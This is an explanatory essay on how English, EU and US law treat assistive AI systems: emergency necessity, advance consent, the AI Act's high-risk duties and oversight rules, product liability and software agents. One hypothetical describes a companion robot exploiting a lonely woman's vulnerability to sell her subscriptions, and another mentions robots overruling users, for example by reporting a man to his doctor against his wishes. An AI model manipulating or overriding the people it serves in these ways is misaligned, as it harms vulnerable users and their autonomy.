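English judges developed a similar rule, called necessity. In *Re F*, a 1989 case about a woman who could not consent to an operation, Lord Goff held that someone may act for another person without her consent if it isn't practicable to communicate with her and a reasonable person would do the same in her best interests. The act must not go against her known wishes, as far as she can form them rationally. American law generally presumes that an unconscious patient would agree to urgent treatment, unless the clinician knows that she refused it.

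These rules support Burzagli's claim about medical treatment, but they exist to protect a doctor or passer-by from being sued. Nobody can sue a robot, so any excuse has to cover the people who built it or set it up. Necessity probably wouldn't cover them, because when the robot was installed they couldn't know whether the woman would be able to answer on the night it acted.

Most life-saving devices don't depend on the emergency rule. A patient with a defibrillator agreed to its shocks beforehand, so the device carries out her decision. Burzagli's claim leaves out advance consent, which is the usual route. Advance consent works best for automation, because a patient can understand a fixed rule before she agrees to it. If a home system will judge for itself what counts as an emergency, she can't know as precisely what she is agreeing to.

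The Mental Capacity Act's protection for carers depends on what the carer reasonably believes at the time. If a door locks automatically while the carer is asleep, nobody forms that belief when it locks. The Act is also stricter about restraint, which includes restricting a person's movement even if she doesn't resist. The carer must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and it must be proportionate. Confining her continuously may amount to a deprivation of liberty, which needs separate authorisation. Shutting off the gas under a forgotten pan doesn't restrict her movement, so it is much easier to justify.

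In England and Wales, a valid advance refusal of treatment has the same force as one made at the time of treatment, even in an emergency. If the treatment would keep the person alive, the refusal must be in writing, signed and witnessed. Telling an AI agent "I don't want CPR" would not meet those conditions, although doctors could treat a record of the conversation as evidence of the person's wishes.

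### What the AI Act means by autonomy

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

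The Act sets no minimum level of autonomy, so whether a system meets this definition depends mainly on whether it makes inferences. According to the preamble, the definition excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined only by people. The Act therefore covers a feeding robot that works out how to pick up a carrot, but not a pill dispenser that opens at eight. This distinction is close to the one between automation and machine autonomy, but not identical. The lock that learned its owner's face is automated, but it counts as an AI system because it infers who is at the door.

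Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the maker did not intend the distortion. For example, it could cover a companion robot that learns when a woman is loneliest and sells her subscriptions at those times until she can't pay her rent. It would not cover a robot that persuades her to take a harmless walk.

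### Which assistive systems are high-risk?

Apart from its bans, the Act does not reserve any of the decisions discussed here for humans. It places its heaviest duties on makers and professional users of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU safety laws and must be assessed by an outside body.

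The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and on 2 August 2028 for products.

| System | Why it might be high-risk | High-risk? | Duties begin |
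|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump that learns how its wearer responds | Medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Home system that judges illness from breathing | The same, if the maker sells it for a medical purpose | Depends on the stated purpose | 2 August 2028 |
| Feeding robot with a camera | Medical device, but often in the lowest class | Usually not | – |
| Companion that infers mood from voice | Emotion recognition is on the list | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
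| Benefits office's program for assessing claims | Deciding on public benefits is on the list | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Claimant's own software agent | Not on the list | Usually not | – |

The Act's risk classifications don't always match how much a user depends on the machine. It exempts some listed systems from high-risk status if they pose little risk, but never those that profile people. Because Burzagli's prototype for reducing loneliness profiles its user, a commercial version would probably be high-risk even if it only suggested films. A woman who can't eat without her feeding robot may get none of the protection that high-risk status brings. The preamble doesn't count pain as an emotion, so a painkiller dispenser that estimates pain would be high-risk as a medical device, not as an emotion recognition system.

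The purpose a maker states for a product can affect its classification. The Omnibus's definition of a safety component excludes AI used only for convenience, automation or other help unrelated to safety. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger someone's health or safety, however the maker describes it.

Many systems will also be exempt for years because of when they went on sale. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, the exemption covers new units of the same model, so a company could launch a model in July 2028 and still sell it unchanged in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. Makers and professional users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

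### Oversight when nobody else is at home

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias.

Under Article 14, a machine may act without a human approving each action, provided that people can monitor it and intervene. An insulin pump, for example, can keep adjusting doses. The article regulates how people may override the machine, but not which decisions they should keep. The three tiers of authority that Arora and colleagues suggest for software agents would help, because makers would have to write down which actions the system may only propose. Arora and colleagues would also have makers specify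 when an agent must stop trying, such as after a set number of attempts or when it is too uncertain.

The Act makes "deployers", the organisations or people who use a system professionally, responsible for overseeing it. If a care company rents a high-risk home system to a woman, the company must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. In the case of the stroke that looked like a nap, these rules would turn some of the company's moral duties into legal ones.

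If the woman buys the same system herself, she is not a deployer, because Osborne Clarke's text excludes personal, non-professional use. She avoids the paperwork, but no one has a deployer's duty to watch the system. The maker must still design it for oversight and monitor how it performs after sale, though it need not have anyone check for changes in her routine, such as longer naps.

### Proposing an action or asking leave to perform it

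Suppose one dispenser tells a woman, "You could take half a tablet now or wait an hour. Which would you like?" Another asks, "May I release half a tablet?" If she says yes to the half tablet, she has agreed to the same dose in both cases. In law, her consent depends less on how the question was worded than on whether she had capacity, was free to refuse and understood what she was agreeing to.

She may have understood less in the second case, because the dispenser never mentioned waiting. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. The dispenser has no such duty, but a doctor who relied on it to obtain consent could hardly meet the duty if the dispenser only asked for permission.

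European medical device law distinguishes advising from acting. It sorts devices into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and all but class I usually need an outside assessment. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa, but moves up if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A device that both diagnoses and treats is in class III if its diagnosis largely determines the treatment, and the regulation lists closed-loop systems as an example. An app that recommends an insulin dose can therefore be in a lower class than a pump that measures glucose and gives the dose. The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in December 2025, so the classes may shift.

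In the United States, the regulation of software that recommends treatment depends partly on who receives the advice. Some of this software is not legally a medical device if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Software that advises patients or their carers doesn't qualify for this exemption. That seems sensible, since a patient who can't check a recommendation may follow it as if it were an order.

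The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has special rules for controllers that adjust insulin automatically and places them in the middle of its three device classes. In non-binding 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA asks makers to plan for sensor failures and a safe fallback mode, and warns that users may become complacent or lose track of what the device is doing. If the FDA approves a maker's plan for software changes in advance, the device may change within that plan after sale without a new application.

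A recommendation can also count as a decision. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these significantly affect them, with exceptions that include explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a care company whose staff almost always follow a program's advice on whose night visits to end, but it would not stop a woman from letting her own medication dispenser choose her dose.

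Burzagli's two systems therefore differ little in law if both explain the alternatives and wait for the user's answer. A system that acts unless the user objects is in a weaker legal position than either, because silence never counts as consent in data protection law and rarely does in contract law.

### Robots as machines

A robot that lifts or fetches things may also be a machine in the legal sense. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive, although some household appliances fall under other laws. If a machine's behaviour develops through learning, its control system must keep it within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy must also give its operator an understandable explanation of what it is about to do and why.

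Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act will not apply directly to makers of AI-driven machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot that relies on machine learning for a safety function already needs an outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation, but until the new requirements apply, it will not have to meet all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

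### When a care robot breaks someone's hip

Suppose that in March 2027 a man buys a robot that helps him stand up from his armchair. He usually rises quickly, so it learns to pull faster. Then pneumonia leaves him weak, the robot still pulls at the faster speed, and he falls and breaks his hip.

His claim against the maker would come under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, and Germany's government approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If he had bought the robot in November 2026, the 1985 rules would apply, even if it injured him years later.

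Both directives hold the maker liable for a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The old one was written for physical goods and left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one expressly includes software, whether it runs inside the robot or on a remote server.

A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The court must consider the needs of the product's intended users, who in this case are often frail, and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The maker therefore can't escape liability simply by showing that the robot learned to pull too fast in the man's living room. The man could receive compensation even if there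 were a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody deserved blame.

He still has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as records of how fast the robot pulled. The court must presume a defect if the maker doesn't comply, if the robot breached a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, he only has to show that a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

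The maker might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although states may exclude this defence. The defence would be hard to argue here, since illness is well known to weaken people. The court could reduce the man's compensation if he had carelessly ignored a warning to reset the robot after an illness. If a paid carer had ignored the warning, the maker would still owe the man the full amount.

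If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, the directive also requires the court to take into account its failure to do so. This would matter to the woman whose system classified her stroke as a nap. It would not make the maker liable for every emergency the system missed, because the court would still consider how reliable people were entitled to expect the system to be.

But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A robot that wrongly refuses a man cake, or reports him to his doctor against his wishes, has overruled him but caused none of these harms. To claim compensation, he would need another legal basis, such as data protection law. A claim that the care company was careless also depends on national law, because in 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for common rules on fault and AI.

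The United Kingdom still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the old directive, and the Law Commission is reviewing the Act. In the United States, liability varies by state, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

### Why a software agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and can change that person's legal position. The agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience, and the principal can sue if the agent breaks these duties. Software can't agree to anything, owe a duty or pay compensation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In 2007 an English judge held that only a person with a mind can be an agent.

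An entity does not need a mind to have legal standing, since companies can be agents. Legislators could give software a similar status. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering this for advanced robots, but the European Commission never proposed it.

A power of attorney is a document that gives someone authority to act for another person. In England and Wales, an attorney under a lasting power, which continues after the person loses capacity, must be an adult or, for property and money only, a trust corporation. A woman therefore can't appoint her home system as her attorney. If she appoints her daughter, the daughter may use software to pay the gas bill each month, but she couldn't let a program decide whether to sell her mother's house, because an attorney generally can't pass on the decisions entrusted to them.

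### How its acts can still bind the user

A program can't be a legal agent, but it can still bind its user to a contract because the law treats its actions as the user's own. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. If a woman's software orders the wrong flavour of sparkling water, she probably has to pay for it. In the EU and the UK, she can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, though not a hotel booking for a particular date.

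A person can be worse off when a program acts for her than when a human agent does. If a human agent goes beyond his instructions, she is often not bound unless she led the other side to think he had the authority. But if a program is merely her tool, its mistake may count as her own.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades in which programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. One side wanted to undo the trades as a mistake, and its case depended on what the other side had known. Since the programs followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the programs. That approach suits automation, but it is less clear whose knowledge would count if a program had worked out the price itself, and the court didn't have to decide this.

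Software agents can also weaken the protection for people who lose capacity. In English law, someone who didn't understand a contract can usually have it set aside only if the other side knew, or should have known, that she lacked capacity. A shopkeeper might notice that a customer is confused, but an online shop receives only a correctly completed order from her agent. An ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who granted it loses capacity, whereas a program with her password will keep making purchases unless somebody stops it.

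A user's permission may not be enough for an AI agent to use a website. Pattison and colleagues describe Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose agent shops for its users. In a preliminary ruling, the court moved towards requiring authorisation from both the user and the platform under American computer misuse law. Zhang and Xu propose a certification scheme that would limit a platform's power to refuse, but it isn't law.

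A man who lets an AI agent file his benefits claim should expect the benefits office to treat every figure in it as his own. If the agent overstates his rent and he receives too much universal credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, the government can recover the money even if he did nothing wrong. To convict him of fraud, a prosecutor would have to show that he was dishonest, and the agent's error alone would not prove that.
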